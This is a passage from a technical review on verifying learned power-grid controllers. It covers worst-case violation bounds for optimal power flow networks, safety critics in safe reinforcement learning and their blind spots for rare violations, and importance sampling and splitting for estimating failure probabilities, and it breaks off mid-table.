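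On average, the exact worst case was 6.7 times the worst in the samples. On the 118-bus grid, the largest generator violation was 149 megawatts (MW) in the samples and 998 MW in the full range, nearly a quarter of the grid's maximum load. The ratio of 32.7 for line overloads on the same grid raises the average considerably, but the median of the 13 published ratios is 5.2, still a large gap after 100,000 samples. The samples correctly showed no line overloads on the 57-bus grid, where the optimizer found none anywhere in the range.

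The paper also reports a much larger figure, that worst cases were on average 255 times the performance on the test set. This figure compares the worst case with the *average* violation over the test samples. On the 118-bus grid, the average generator violation was 8.2 MW, and even the worst sampled violation was 18 times that. The ratio would therefore be large even if the sample included the true worst case, so the 6.7 is the relevant figure for how much sampling missed. The same caution applies to the claim in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025), which cites three studies, that worst-case performance is often orders of magnitude worse than average.

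Venzke and colleagues call their results exact, but the results still depend on the training and test samples. To save time, they fixed about 57% of the ReLU units on or off because those units had never switched in any of these samples. If an untested set of loads does switch one, the encoding no longer matches the network there, and the search could miss a larger violation.

The worst cases lay at the edges of the load range. On three grids, narrowing the range from 60–100% to 68–92% cut every worst-case figure by more than 80%. The researchers therefore suggest training a network on a wider range than the one it will be used on.

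Choosing a network by its average violation on test samples can mean choosing the one with the larger worst-case violation. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, added penalties for breaking physical limits to the training objective. On the 118-bus grid, one version reduced the worst generator violation from 572 to 177 MW but raised the average violation on the test samples from 0.66 to 3.23 MW.

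### Zero violations in 5,000 samples

Giraud and colleagues studied the full AC version of the problem, which is nonlinear and includes voltages, on grids with 57 to 793 buses. They generated 55,000 load patterns for each grid and set aside 5,000 of them for testing. Loads again ranged from 60% to 100% of nominal, but they had a correlation of 0.75, so they tended to rise and fall together.

They trained two kinds of network. A *power network* predicts the generators' power and voltage settings, and a conventional solver then computes the rest of the grid's state. A *voltage network* predicts the voltage at every bus, from which simple formulas give the generator outputs and line flows. They trained each kind with and without an extra penalty, which is based on a linear bound on the worst violations over the whole load range. The bound is quick to compute, and training with the penalty lowers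 it even where there are no samples.

The table shows how far the power networks exceeded generators' limits on active power, the kind of power that does useful work. Neither version exceeded these limits in the test samples.

| Grid | Largest violation in 5,000 samples | Certified bound, ordinary training | Certified bound, trained with the penalty | Reduction in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
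| 57-bus | 0.00 | 2.37 | 1.31 | 45% |
| 118-bus | 0.00 | 6.06 | 1.14 | 81% |
| 300-bus | 0.00 | 29.73 | 16.50 | 45% |
| 793-bus | 0.00 | 38.86 | 4.11 | 89% |

The figures are in per unit, or multiples of a base value, which Giraud and colleagues don't state. With the usual base for these test grids, 100 megavolt-amperes, 2.37 per unit is 237 MW (19% of the 57-bus grid's nominal load) and 38.86 is 3,886 MW (29% of the 793-bus grid's nominal load). They write that the penalty cut these violations by at least 55%, but their figures imply a cut of only 45% on two grids. The 55% appears to be the share that remained.

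The penalty barely changed the power networks' training time, and the generator settings were as close to the cheapest plan as before.

The zeros apply to only one kind of limit. The ordinary power networks overloaded lines in the test samples on three of the four grids. Those overloads have no certified bound because the line flows come from an iterative solver, and the verifier can't compute bounds through it.

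### How much of the gap is real

In the table, 38.86 per unit is an upper bound on how far the 793-bus network can exceed a generator's limit. The true worst case is somewhere between 0 and that bound. Giraud and colleagues gave each search 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the larger ones, and they say that more time could tighten the bounds.

The voltage networks show how loose a bound can be. Their samples did contain violations, so we also know that the true worst case is at least as bad as the worst violation sampled.

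| Grid | Worst active-power violation, ordinary training | Worst active-power violation, trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 57-bus | Between 0.10 and 68.89 | Between 0.30 and 0.73 |
| 118-bus | Between 1.21 and 70.98 | Between 1.48 and 2.32 |
| 300-bus | Between 3.80 and 171.85 | Between 3.70 and 17.20 |
| 793-bus | Between 0.75 and 3,820 | Between 0.76 and 4.66 |

With the same base, 3,820 per unit would be 29 times the entire load on the grid. Giraud and colleagues attribute such figures to loose approximations that build up through the calculation. But some of the error could be real. In their example, a voltage error of 0.01 per unit on a line with very low impedance becomes a current error of about 50 per unit.

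The penalty made these networks much easier to analyze. On the 118-bus grid, the true worst case is known to within a factor of 1.6, compared with a factor of 59 without the penalty. But the results don't prove that the penalty made the networks safer. On the 57-bus grid, the ordinary network's true worst case might be as low as 0.10, while the network trained with the penalty had a violation of 0.30 in its samples. The penalty probably did reduce the true worst case a lot, given how far the bounds fell, but part of the fall must come from the proofs becoming easier.

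Whenever the verifier returns "no" during the binary search, it also returns a set of loads that causes a definite violation. The published algorithm reports only the certified bound. If it also reported the largest violation it had found, readers would know how much of each bound was confirmed by an actual violation.

Giraud and colleagues point out that operators can cap a generator setting that is too high. This keeps the generator within its limit, but another generator then has to supply the missing power. If the cap removes several hundred megawatts, a different generator or line may exceed its limit instead.

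For the voltage network with the penalty on the 57-bus grid, the verifier proved a bound of zero, meaning that no loads in the range would overload a line. However, the proof applies to flows calculated from the network's predicted voltages, which don't match the actual loads perfectly. The mismatch in active power at individual buses averaged 1.6% on that grid and 15% on the 793-bus grid, so a similar proof for the larger grid would be less informative about the real lines.

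### Loads that rise together and loads that don't

Part of the gap may also come from load patterns that are in the certified range but hardly ever occur. The verifier covers every combination of loads between 60% and 100%, including one where half the districts in a city are at their peak while their neighbors are at their minimum. Such a pattern almost never appears when loads are sampled with a correlation of 0.75.

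Suppose a violation depends on ten loads, each equally likely to be anywhere in its range. The table compares independent loads with loads that have a correlation of 0.75 under a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model.

| Loads that cause the violation | Probability if independent | Probability if correlated |
|---|---|---|
| All ten in the top tenth of their range | $10^{-10}$ | About 1.2% |
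| Five in the top tenth, five in the bottom tenth | $10^{-10}$ | About $3\times10^{-24}$ |

In the first row, a test with 5,000 correlated samples would include about 60 violations, while a test with independent samples would almost certainly include none. If real loads are correlated, the independent test would miss a violation that happens about once in every 80 load patterns. The *PGLearn* (2025) datasets avoid this problem by using a shared load factor like GENCO's.

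Both tests would miss the violation in the second row, but that violation would never matter on a grid whose loads really behave this way. A verifier treats the two rows identically because both patterns are in the range, so a certified bound of 38.86 could reflect a pattern like either of them.

One remedy is to leave unrealistic patterns out of the range. The encoding of Venzke and colleagues allows any linear restriction on the loads, such as a maximum difference between neighboring districts. For a verifier that accepts only simple ranges, Li and colleagues describe proving that for every input, either the limit holds or the input is outside the set of interest. The bound would then be more relevant, but only if the excluded patterns really are unrealistic. An outage in one district or a sudden change in solar output might produce one of them.

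### What a worst case leaves out

A certified bound doesn't show how likely a violation is. If a network has a worst-case violation of 500 MW, a violation that large could happen every winter or less than once in the lifetime of the grid. The bound is most useful when it is so small that even the worst violation would be harmless, because then the probability doesn't matter.

When the bound is large, an operator needs to know how common the dangerous inputs are. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that knowing at least one violation exists is often not enough to judge how vulnerable a learned controller is. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) describes an algorithm that measures the unsafe share of the input range. It keeps splitting the range in half until each piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the sizes of the unsafe pieces.

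The paper calls this share the violation rate and says it can be interpreted as a probability. That is true only if every input in the range is equally likely. In the example above, the inputs with all ten loads in their top tenth make up $10^{-10}$ of the range, but the correlated loads fall in that region 1.2% of the time. To estimate how often a violation will happen, a verifier has to weight each piece by how often the grid's loads fall in it. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) extends the splitting method to probabilities. The result still depends on an accurate model of the loads, as an estimate from sampling does.

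### Controllers that act over time

The OPF networks above make one decision from one set of loads, whereas a grid controller makes a long series of decisions, each of which affects the next situation. Two settings can each be within the limits even though no generator could move from one to the other in five minutes. Giraud and colleagues leave these ramping limits for future work.

Proving that every action is safe for one step is also not enough, because an action that breaks no limit now, such as using up reserve, can lead to a state where no safe action exists.

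One way to cover several steps is to calculate a box that contains every state the system could reach after one step, use this box as the starting range for the next step, and so on. Each box has to include some states that can't occur, and the excess can build up. If each box were 5% wider than necessary and this compounded, the box after one day of five-minute steps would be over a million times too wide. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) instead describes joining copies of the controller and the system model into one large calculation and bounding them all at once. This can give tighter bounds, but the calculation grows with every step.

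Li and colleagues explain a more elegant method, in which a verifier proves that from every state in some safe set, the controller's next action leads to another state in the same set. A system that starts in the set then stays there forever, because the proof applies again at each step. The set can also allow for disturbances, such as load deviations, as long as they have a known maximum size.

It is difficult to find such a set for a large system and prove that it works. One benchmark for such proofs in the 2026 competition has nine control tasks with two to six state variables each, whereas the loads alone in a 118-bus grid number 99. The proof also assumes a particular model of the system, and losing a line changes that model. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) formulates the worst-case problem for line flows under the N-1 criterion, but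 for a neural network that makes a single decision. To cover a controller through an outage, a proof would have to show that the grid is still in a safe set immediately after losing any one line, and that the controller then keeps it in one.

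## Why learned safety estimators miss rare violations

It is hard to prove how a controller will behave over time on a large grid, so developers often train a second network, called a safety critic, to predict violations and use it to block dangerous actions. Like the controller, the critic learns from data. If the data contain few violations, the critic has few examples of them to learn from, and testers have few cases on which to check it.

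### How a safety critic works

Two papers did much to establish the method. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) trained critics for simulated and physical robots, following a design by Srinivasan and colleagues. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained critics that deliberately overestimate risk.

A safety critic takes a state $s$ and a proposed action $a$, and estimates

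$$Q(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s',a')]$$

where $c$ is 1 if the state violates a limit and 0 otherwise, $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action the controller will take there, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. The factor $1-c$ is there because a run ends at its first violation, so nothing after that counts.

The value of $Q$ is 1 in a violating state, $\gamma$ one step before a certain violation, and $\gamma^2$ two steps before. In general, $Q$ is the average of $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation, and runs without a violation count as zero. If $\gamma$ is 1, $Q$ is the probability of a violation during the rest of the run.

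The critic learns from recorded transitions. For each one, training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared difference between its current estimate for $(s,a)$ and the right-hand side of the formula, which is computed with the network's own estimate for the next step. The label $c$ is the only outside information. Steps before a violation all have $c=0$, so the critic can learn that a step is dangerous only after it has learned that the following step is. The estimate made 20 steps before a violation therefore depends on a chain of 20 later estimates, each with its own errors.

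In use, the critic blocks any action whose estimate is above a threshold. In *Recovery RL*, a separate recovery policy then picks a replacement. Bharadhwaj and colleagues instead sample 100 actions from the controller and carry out the one with the lowest estimate. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that *Recovery RL* protects the robot if the critic's estimates are correct and the recovery actions lower the risk.

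### Unlikely outcomes and unfamiliar states

Suppose a safety critic blocks any action whose estimated chance of causing a violation is above 5%. On an ordinary evening, a grid controller proposes a switching action that will overload a line only if a certain transformer fails before midnight, which has a 0.1% chance of happening. The critic has trained on thousands of similar evenings and correctly estimates the risk at 0.1%. This is below the threshold, so the critic allows the action, and the line overloads on about one such evening in 1,000.

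Now suppose the controller proposes the same action during a heat wave, with two other lines out for maintenance. An overload is almost certain. The critic has no training data from such conditions and again returns 0.001, because that was a typical value on the evenings it trained on, so the action passes and the line overloads.

The critic misses the violation in both cases and gives the same output, but the two cases need different remedies. On the ordinary evening, the estimate is already correct, so more data would not help. Developers could lower the threshold below 0.1%, but the critic would then block almost any action that depends on equipment continuing to work. The N-1 criterion avoids this problem because it does not depend on how likely each failure is. In the heat wave, the estimate is a guess. Data from similar days would improve it, but a slightly lower threshold would make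 no difference. Hand-designed estimators can also go wrong in unusual conditions, as linear contingency screens do on a stressed grid.

One way to spot an estimate that is only a guess is to train several critics from different random starting points and compare their estimates. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained five critics for a simulated four-legged robot, where a violation is a fall, and used, in effect, the average of the two most pessimistic estimates. In an example run, the estimates differed most when predicted safety dropped sharply. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence, since networks with the same design and data can make the same error.

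In the same experiment, the critic missed a larger share of falls when the states were less familiar. Ju and colleagues trained it on flat ground and tested it with disturbances twice as large as in training. It missed 8% of falls on flat ground and 18% on uneven ground.

### Too few violations to learn from

Networks train on small batches of transitions drawn at random from a store of past experience. The table shows how often a batch of 256 transitions contains no violations.

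| Violation rate | Violations in a store of 1 million transitions | Batches of 256 with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 77% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 97% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.7% |

This imbalance would not matter with unlimited data and training time, because the squared error is smallest when the estimate is correct. But if 1 in 1,000 transitions were a violation, a critic that returned zero for everything would have a mean squared error of only 0.001, because the training targets for all the other transitions would be zero. That leaves little error for training to remove, and the few violations the critic can learn from may not resemble the next one.

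As a controller learns to violate constraints less often, it moves down this table. Ju and colleagues point out that the critic's training data then include a growing share of safe cases, and the critic can lose its ability to recognize failures it once detected. The controller may then return to unsafe behavior it had learned to avoid.

Blocking an action also keeps its outcome out of the data, so if the critic wrongly blocks a safe action, the mistake can persist. If the critic instead underestimates an action's risk, training is more likely to correct the error, because the controller takes the action and sometimes causes a violation. But if the violation happens once in 1,000 attempts, the correction will be slow, and it stops when developers freeze the critic for deployment.

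### Violations far ahead

Discounting lowers the estimated risk of distant violations. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a violation that is certain to happen in 300 steps has a $Q$ of $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. On a grid with five-minute steps, that is 25 hours ahead. A 10% chance of a violation in 100 steps, a little over eight hours, has a $Q$ of 3.7% and would fall below a 5% threshold.

Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 would increase the first figure to 74%, but it could also let more error build up. If every update shifts the estimate by a small amount $b$ in the same direction, the total error can reach $b/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100b$ when $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $1{,}000b$ when it is 0.999.

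Ju and colleagues avoid discounting future violations in this way. Their critic predicts whether the robot will stay upright for a fixed number of steps, and they label each recorded state according to whether it did. They tested windows of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps, keeping the rest of the method the same. The robot stayed up most reliably with 25 steps, or half a second. With one step, it fell more often under strong disturbances. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and interfered too much, which sometimes caused more falls.

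Half a second of warning may be enough to save a stumbling robot. But a grid controller that uses up its reserve in the morning may not cause a violation until the evening peak, and a critic that looks only a short time ahead would label the morning's decisions safe.

### Picking actions by their estimated risk

A critic can be right on average over all possible actions and still be wrong about the actions the controller takes. Suppose ten actions each have a true risk of 6%, and the threshold is 5%, so the critic should block them all. Suppose the critic's errors are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The chance that at least one of the ten actions gets an estimate below 5% is then 82%. With 100 actions, it is virtually certain. The errors for similar actions are usually related, so the real effect is smaller, but any method that searches for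 actions with low estimates will tend to find those whose risk the critic underestimates. This applies both to picking the lowest of 100 estimates and to the recovery policy in *Recovery RL*, which is trained to minimize the critic's output. Choosing the best of 20 saved networks by test score produces the same kind of bias.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, argue that this bias is a major reason why controllers break limits during training. They studied cost critics, which estimate the total discounted cost of the rest of a run instead of the probability of a violation. If each estimate contains random noise $\epsilon$ with an average of zero, then

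$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{a}\,(Q(s,a)+\epsilon_a)\big] \le \min_{a}\, Q(s,a)$$

so the lowest estimate is on average no higher than the lowest true cost, and usually below it. Training then feeds that low figure into the target for the previous step, and the error spreads.

To check this, researchers trained controllers for simulated robots with two established methods, constrained policy optimization (CPO) and a refined Lagrangian method. At various points in training, they compared the critic's estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes under the current controller. The estimates were consistently too low in several tasks.

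That is good evidence of underestimation, and it shows that the problem can occur even when violations aren't rare. The tasks allow a total cost of 25 per run, so the critics had plenty of steps that incurred a cost to learn from. The cause is less certain, because a network whose outputs start near zero would also underestimate costs for a while, even if nobody used it to choose actions.

In one comparison, Gao and colleagues trained two critics and used the higher of their two estimates, whereas a standard remedy for selection bias in rewards uses the lower. This reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it. They suggest that the two critics' errors were too similar for one to correct the other. The reduction fits their explanation of the bias, but using the higher estimate would have raised the estimates whatever the cause.

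### Averages that hide the worst runs

Even a perfect cost critic can miss rare disasters if it only estimates an average, because many harmless runs can offset one terrible one.

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on the whole distribution of costs. After each batch of runs, the method divides each run's cost by the limit, counts anything above 1 as 1, and compares the results with a reference distribution that the developers consider acceptable. The further the runs depart from the reference, the higher the calculated bound on risk. If the bound exceeds 0.10, the next training update leaves out the reward and optimizes only for lower cost.

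The method uses CPO for its updates, so comparing it with plain CPO shows what the check adds. The table covers the last fifth of training on four simulated navigation tasks. The rewards are averaged over only the runs that stayed within the limit.

| Task | Runs within the limit, CPO | Runs within the limit, SteinGate | Reward, CPO | Reward, SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reaching goals | 26% | 98.7% | 19.2 | 9.8 |
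| Car, reaching goals | 26% | 99.8% | 22.9 | 12.7 |
| Point robot, circling | 78% | 99.2% | 47.2 | 46.2 |
| Car, circling | 58% | 99.7% | 18.2 | 16.8 |

The large improvement in safety barely reduced reward on one of the circling tasks but cut it by about half on the tasks with goals. A rival method that models extreme costs directly was about as safe on the goal tasks, but its rewards there were much lower, at 3.7 and 3.2.

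These results don't show how much of the improvement comes from examining the tail. CPO's average cost was often close to or above the limit, so some of its failures came from not keeping the average within that limit, which is its own target. Unlike CPO, SteinGate also switches completely to reducing cost when its check fails. Testing a version of SteinGate that switched whenever the average cost was too high would have separated the two effects.

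Each check also uses too few runs to detect rare violations: 16 on the goal tasks and 40 on the circling tasks. If 1% of runs break the limit, about 85% of the 16-run batches will contain no violation. When a batch has no violations and its average risk is low, the software uses that average instead of the more cautious bound. Every cost above the limit counts as 1, so a run slightly over the limit is scored the same as a catastrophic one.

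### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy for underestimation is to make the critic pessimistic. Bharadhwaj and colleagues add a term to the usual squared error, so that training minimizes

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-\text{target})^2\big]$$

The first term lowers the estimates for actions in the data and raises them for actions the current controller would choose. This makes actions that the controller favors but has rarely tried look riskier, and a larger $\alpha$ strengthens the effect.

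On five simulated robot tasks, this cut failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. One of those methods also used a safety critic but relied on disagreement within an ensemble instead of the extra term. It also reached a failure rate near zero, but later. The controllers learned their tasks more slowly when Bharadhwaj and colleagues set a stricter limit on failures, and even with a limit of zero they failed quite a few times early on. The researchers explain that the critic is inaccurate at first, and that a robot whose only safety signal is failure has to fail a few times to learn anything.

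The extra term also has no direct effect on the estimate in states the controller has never visited, which matters for rare violations. Both of its parts use states from the stored data, so it makes unfamiliar actions look dangerous only in familiar states.

Another remedy is to train the critic on more violations. Ju and colleagues keep safe and unsafe examples in separate stores and draw 80% of every batch from the unsafe one, however rare falls become. This prevents the critic from forgetting old failures, but its outputs no longer match real probabilities. If 0.1% of states are unsafe but 80% of the training examples are, a classifier trained this way will overstate the odds of a violation by a factor of about 4,000. An output of 50% corresponds to a true risk of about 1 in 4,000. Developers can convert the outputs to true probabilities if they know the true share of unsafe states, but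 this share changes as the controller improves.

Oversampling also repeats examples without adding new ones. A batch of 256 would include 205 unsafe examples. If only 100 were stored, each would appear about twice in every batch, and the critic could memorize them instead of learning what they have in common.

Ju and colleagues compared their critic with SafeFall, an earlier predictor of robot falls. In the table, a missed fall is one that the predictor labeled safe. The paper calls this a false positive, though the usual term is false negative.

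| Measure | New critic, flat ground | SafeFall, flat ground | New critic, uneven ground | SafeFall, uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed falls | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| False alarms | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Average warning before a fall | 30 steps | 12 steps | 25 steps | 17 steps |

The new critic missed fewer falls and gave earlier warnings, but raised nearly five times as many false alarms. That is probably a good trade for a robot that only has to adjust its step, but it would be less attractive on a grid where each false alarm meant starting an expensive generator. The experiment doesn't show how much the separate stores contributed, because the new critic also uses pessimistic averaging and labels states differently, and it was not tested with a single store.

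Gao and colleagues' own remedy, MICE, remembers where violations happened. It stores unsafe states and adds an extra cost to any state that resembles them. The extra cost is the square root of the summed similarities to the ten nearest stored states, where the similarity at distance $l$ is

$$K = \frac{0.001}{l^2 + 0.001}$$

Similarity is 1 for an identical state but only 0.09 at a distance of 0.1, so the warning is quite local.

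In Gao and colleagues' tests on eight simulated tasks, MICE brought the estimates close to the true costs and reduced violations, generally without lowering rewards. An ablation shows that it matters where the extra cost is added. When they replaced it with a fixed amount added everywhere, rewards fell, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3.

The memory can cause false alarms because a state that resembles a past violation may be safe for a controller that has since learned to handle it. MICE limits this by comparing its estimates with the costs in recent runs and reducing the extra cost when the estimates look too high. This works well when violations are common, but when they are rare, most recent runs contain none, so even a correct estimate of a small risk would look too high and MICE would reduce the extra cost when it shouldn't.

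Graded costs let a critic learn from small violations as well as serious ones. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, use essentially the same recursion as above, but replace the yes-or-no label $c$ with

$$s = 1 - e^{-\varpi H}$$

where $H$ measures the size of the violation and $\varpi$ sets the sensitivity. With $\varpi$ at 1, a violation of size 0.1 gives a value of about 0.1, and one of size 2 gives 0.86. In practice, they smooth the formula so that states just inside the limit also get a small positive value, which allows the critic to learn from near misses.

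With smoothing, the critic's output is no longer a probability. A value of 0.1 might mean a certain but trivial overload or a 10% chance of a severe one, and an operator would want to treat these very differently. Safe states also no longer score exactly zero, so developers have to choose a cutoff. Finally, some failures have no mild version. For example, a grid that is stable until a particular line trips and then collapses may give the critic no small violations to learn from.

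Thananjeyan and colleagues collect examples of violations before the controller starts learning. For a robot navigating a maze, they provide a few examples of running into walls. For a power grid, engineers could do this by deliberately creating overloads in a simulator. This is probably the best way to give a critic its first examples, but people can only stage the failures they think of.

None of these remedies provides an example of a failure that nobody has seen or imagined. Pessimism might still raise the critic's estimate for such a failure, but it would also raise the estimates for many unusual days when nothing goes wrong.

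### Testing the estimator

Developers can measure how many violations a critic catches, but when violations are rare, even a large test contains few of them. Suppose a test of 10,000 scenarios contains ten violations and the critic catches nine. The observed detection rate is 90%, but the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the miss rate is about 39%, so the result only supports a true detection rate of at least about 61%. Catching all ten would raise that lower limit to only 74%. To show with the same confidence that it catches at least 90% of violations, the critic would have to catch 29 out of 29. If violations occur in one scenario in 1,000, finding 29 takes about 29,000 scenarios.

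As with violation rates, the violations have to be independent, so an overload that lasts for ten time steps counts once.

Overall accuracy hides the problem because nearly all the scenarios are safe. Suppose that the critic in this example also raises 100 false alarms.

| Estimator | Violations caught | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels everything safe | 0 of 10 | 0 | 99.9% |
| The critic | 9 of 10 | 100 | 99.0% |

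The useless estimator is more accurate than the critic. The critic's false-alarm rate is only 1%, but 100 of its 109 alarms are false, so operators might start to ignore them.

Accuracy was no more helpful in the comparison with SafeFall. On flat ground, Ju and colleagues report an accuracy of 61.6% for their critic and 62.0% for SafeFall, although SafeFall missed twice as many falls. These accuracies are also hard to reconcile with the error rates in the same table, which imply an accuracy of at least 74% in every test. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The rates of missed falls and false alarms are therefore more useful than the accuracy, but they also need some caution.

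The share of violations a critic catches also depends on which controller caused them. Suppose a controller without a critic causes 1,000 violations, and the critic would have caught 900 of them. Developers then retrain the controller with the critic blocking its actions. Training steers the controller away from actions the critic rates as dangerous and toward those it wrongly rates as safe, so the critic may catch far fewer than 90% of the violations the retrained controller attempts. To measure that share, testers would have to run the retrained controller with the critic recording its estimates but not blocking anything. A good controller will cause very few violations, so ordinary simulation could take a long time to find enough of them.

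## Searching for rare failures and estimating their probability

To find violations faster, testers often choose scenarios that are likely to cause them instead of drawing scenarios at random. They may want to find one failure, or to estimate how often failures happen.

Finding one failure is easier than estimating the probability of failure. A single scenario in which the controller breaks a limit proves that it can fail, and engineers can replay the scenario to learn why. The tester can find this scenario by any method, because the simulation confirms the failure.

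To estimate how often the controller fails, the tester has to find every common kind of failure and work out how likely each one is. A search may return 500 failures that all come from the same weakness. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) adds an intermediate task, finding the most likely failure, which helps engineers decide what to fix first.

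### Importance sampling

Let $x$ describe a scenario, let $p(x)$ be its probability density in operation, and let $F$ be the set of scenarios in which the controller fails. The failure probability $\mu$ is the integral of $p$ over $F$. Multiplying and dividing by another density $q(x)$ leaves it unchanged:

$$\mu = \int_F p(x)\,dx = \int_F \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx$$

The last expression is an average over scenarios drawn from $q$. A tester can therefore draw $n$ scenarios from $q$, run the controller on each, and calculate

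$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[x_i \in F]$$

If $q$ makes a scenario 1,000 times as common as it is in operation, a failure in that scenario counts as a thousandth of a failure. The earlier correction for tests with too many outage days worked the same way. The estimate is right on average for any $q$ that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing, but a poor choice of $q$ can make it vary enormously from one test to the next.

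The ideal sampling distribution is $q^*(x) = p(x)/\mu$ inside $F$ and zero elsewhere. Every run would then fail with a weight of exactly $\mu$, so a single run would give the exact failure probability. But as *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (2026) points out, writing down $q^*$ requires knowing both the failure probability $\mu$ and the exact set of failures $F$. Practical methods have to learn an approximation from their runs.

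In a simple example, the load deviation $x$, measured in standard deviations, follows a standard normal distribution, and the controller overloads a line whenever $x$ exceeds 4. The failure probability is $3.17\times10^{-5}$, or about 1 in 32,000. Plain sampling needs about 3.2 million runs to estimate it with a relative standard error of 10%.

Now let $q$ be a normal distribution centered at 4. The weight of a failure is

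$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-4)^2/2}} = e^{8-4x}$$

which is about 1/3,000 at $x=4$ and 1/160,000 at $x=5$. Half of the runs fail, and about 450 runs are enough for a 10% error, a saving of 7,000 times.

A sampler that finds more failures does not necessarily estimate their probability more accurately. If $q$ were centered at 8, almost every run would fail, but reducing the estimate's error to 10% would take about 1.1 million runs, because most of the failure probability comes from deviations just above 4, which this sampler would rarely produce.

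### The missed failure region

Suppose the controller also fails when $x$ is below −4, because low demand pushes a voltage above its limit. The true failure probability is now $6.33\times10^{-5}$. A tester who doesn't know about the second region runs the same sampler, centered at 4. The chance that a given run lands below −4 is about $6\times10^{-16}$, so the test won't include one. After 450 runs, the tester reports $3.17\times10^{-5}$ with a standard error of 10%. This estimate is half the true value and ten standard errors away from it. More runs would shrink the standard error but leave the estimate near the same wrong value.

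The formula is still correct on average, because a run that landed below −4 would have a weight of around 50 billion, enough to make up for all the runs that missed the region. But reducing the error to 10% would take about $10^{17}$ runs.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result and warns that standard diagnostic checks won't reveal the problem. The estimate can be too low by much more than a factor of two. If the second region began at −3 instead of −4, it would be 43 times as likely as the first, and the same sampler's estimate would be about 1/44 of the true probability.

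A tester who knew about both regions could draw half the runs from a normal distribution centered at 4 and half from one centered at −4. About 450 runs would then be enough to estimate the total failure probability to within 10%.

Someone who doesn't know about the second region can use defensive importance sampling, which draws some of the runs, say 10%, from $p$ itself. No weight can then exceed 10, so the estimate can't be much worse than one from the plain runs alone. But this method rarely finds the missing region. In a test of 10,000 runs, about 1,000 would come from $p$, and the chance that any of them falls below −4 is only 3%. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) combines a broad distribution of this kind with several samplers that focus on failures, to improve coverage of regions the search has barely explored.

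Plain runs can also bound the probability of failures that a search missed. If $n$ of them include no failures outside the known regions, the total probability of such failures is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence (the rule of three). For 10,000 runs, this bound is 0.03%, nearly ten times the estimate for the known region. Importance sampling can precisely estimate the probability of failure in a known region with a few hundred runs, but it doesn't lower the bound for unknown regions.

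Testers of a power grid controller can cover every single-line outage by running a separate search with each line out of service, but each search could still miss a dangerous pattern of loads.

### Splitting

Splitting, also called subset simulation, reaches a rare event through a chain of less rare ones. It needs a score that rises as the system approaches failure, such as peak line loading. If $F_1$, $F_2$ and so on are sets of scenarios with higher and higher scores, ending with the failures themselves, then

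$$\mu = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\,P(F_3 \mid F_2)\cdots$$

A common version works as follows:

1. Run 1,000 random scenarios and keep the 100 with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the first threshold.
2. Make small random changes to these 100 to produce 900 new scenarios, rejecting any change that takes the score below the threshold. A further rule keeps the new scenarios in the proportions that $p$ implies.
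3. Keep the best 100 of the resulting 1,000, raise the threshold, and repeat until it reaches the limit.

In the normal example with one failure region, the thresholds are about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72, and 32% of the scenarios above the last threshold also exceed 4. The estimate is therefore $0.1^4 \times 0.32$, or about $3.2\times10^{-5}$. It takes 4,600 runs and has an error of about 20% at best. Plain sampling would need about 830,000 runs for the same error. The real error is larger because the new scenarios resemble the ones they came from.

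Liu, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events*, applied splitting to a nine-bus grid with two wind farms. They simulated a severe short circuit with random loads and wind speeds, and estimated how often it would make the generators lose synchronism. The score was the difference between the time protection took to clear the fault and the longest time the grid could have tolerated. They repeated the test 100 times with about 3,700 runs each.

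| Method | Average estimate | Variation between tests | Average number of unstable cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
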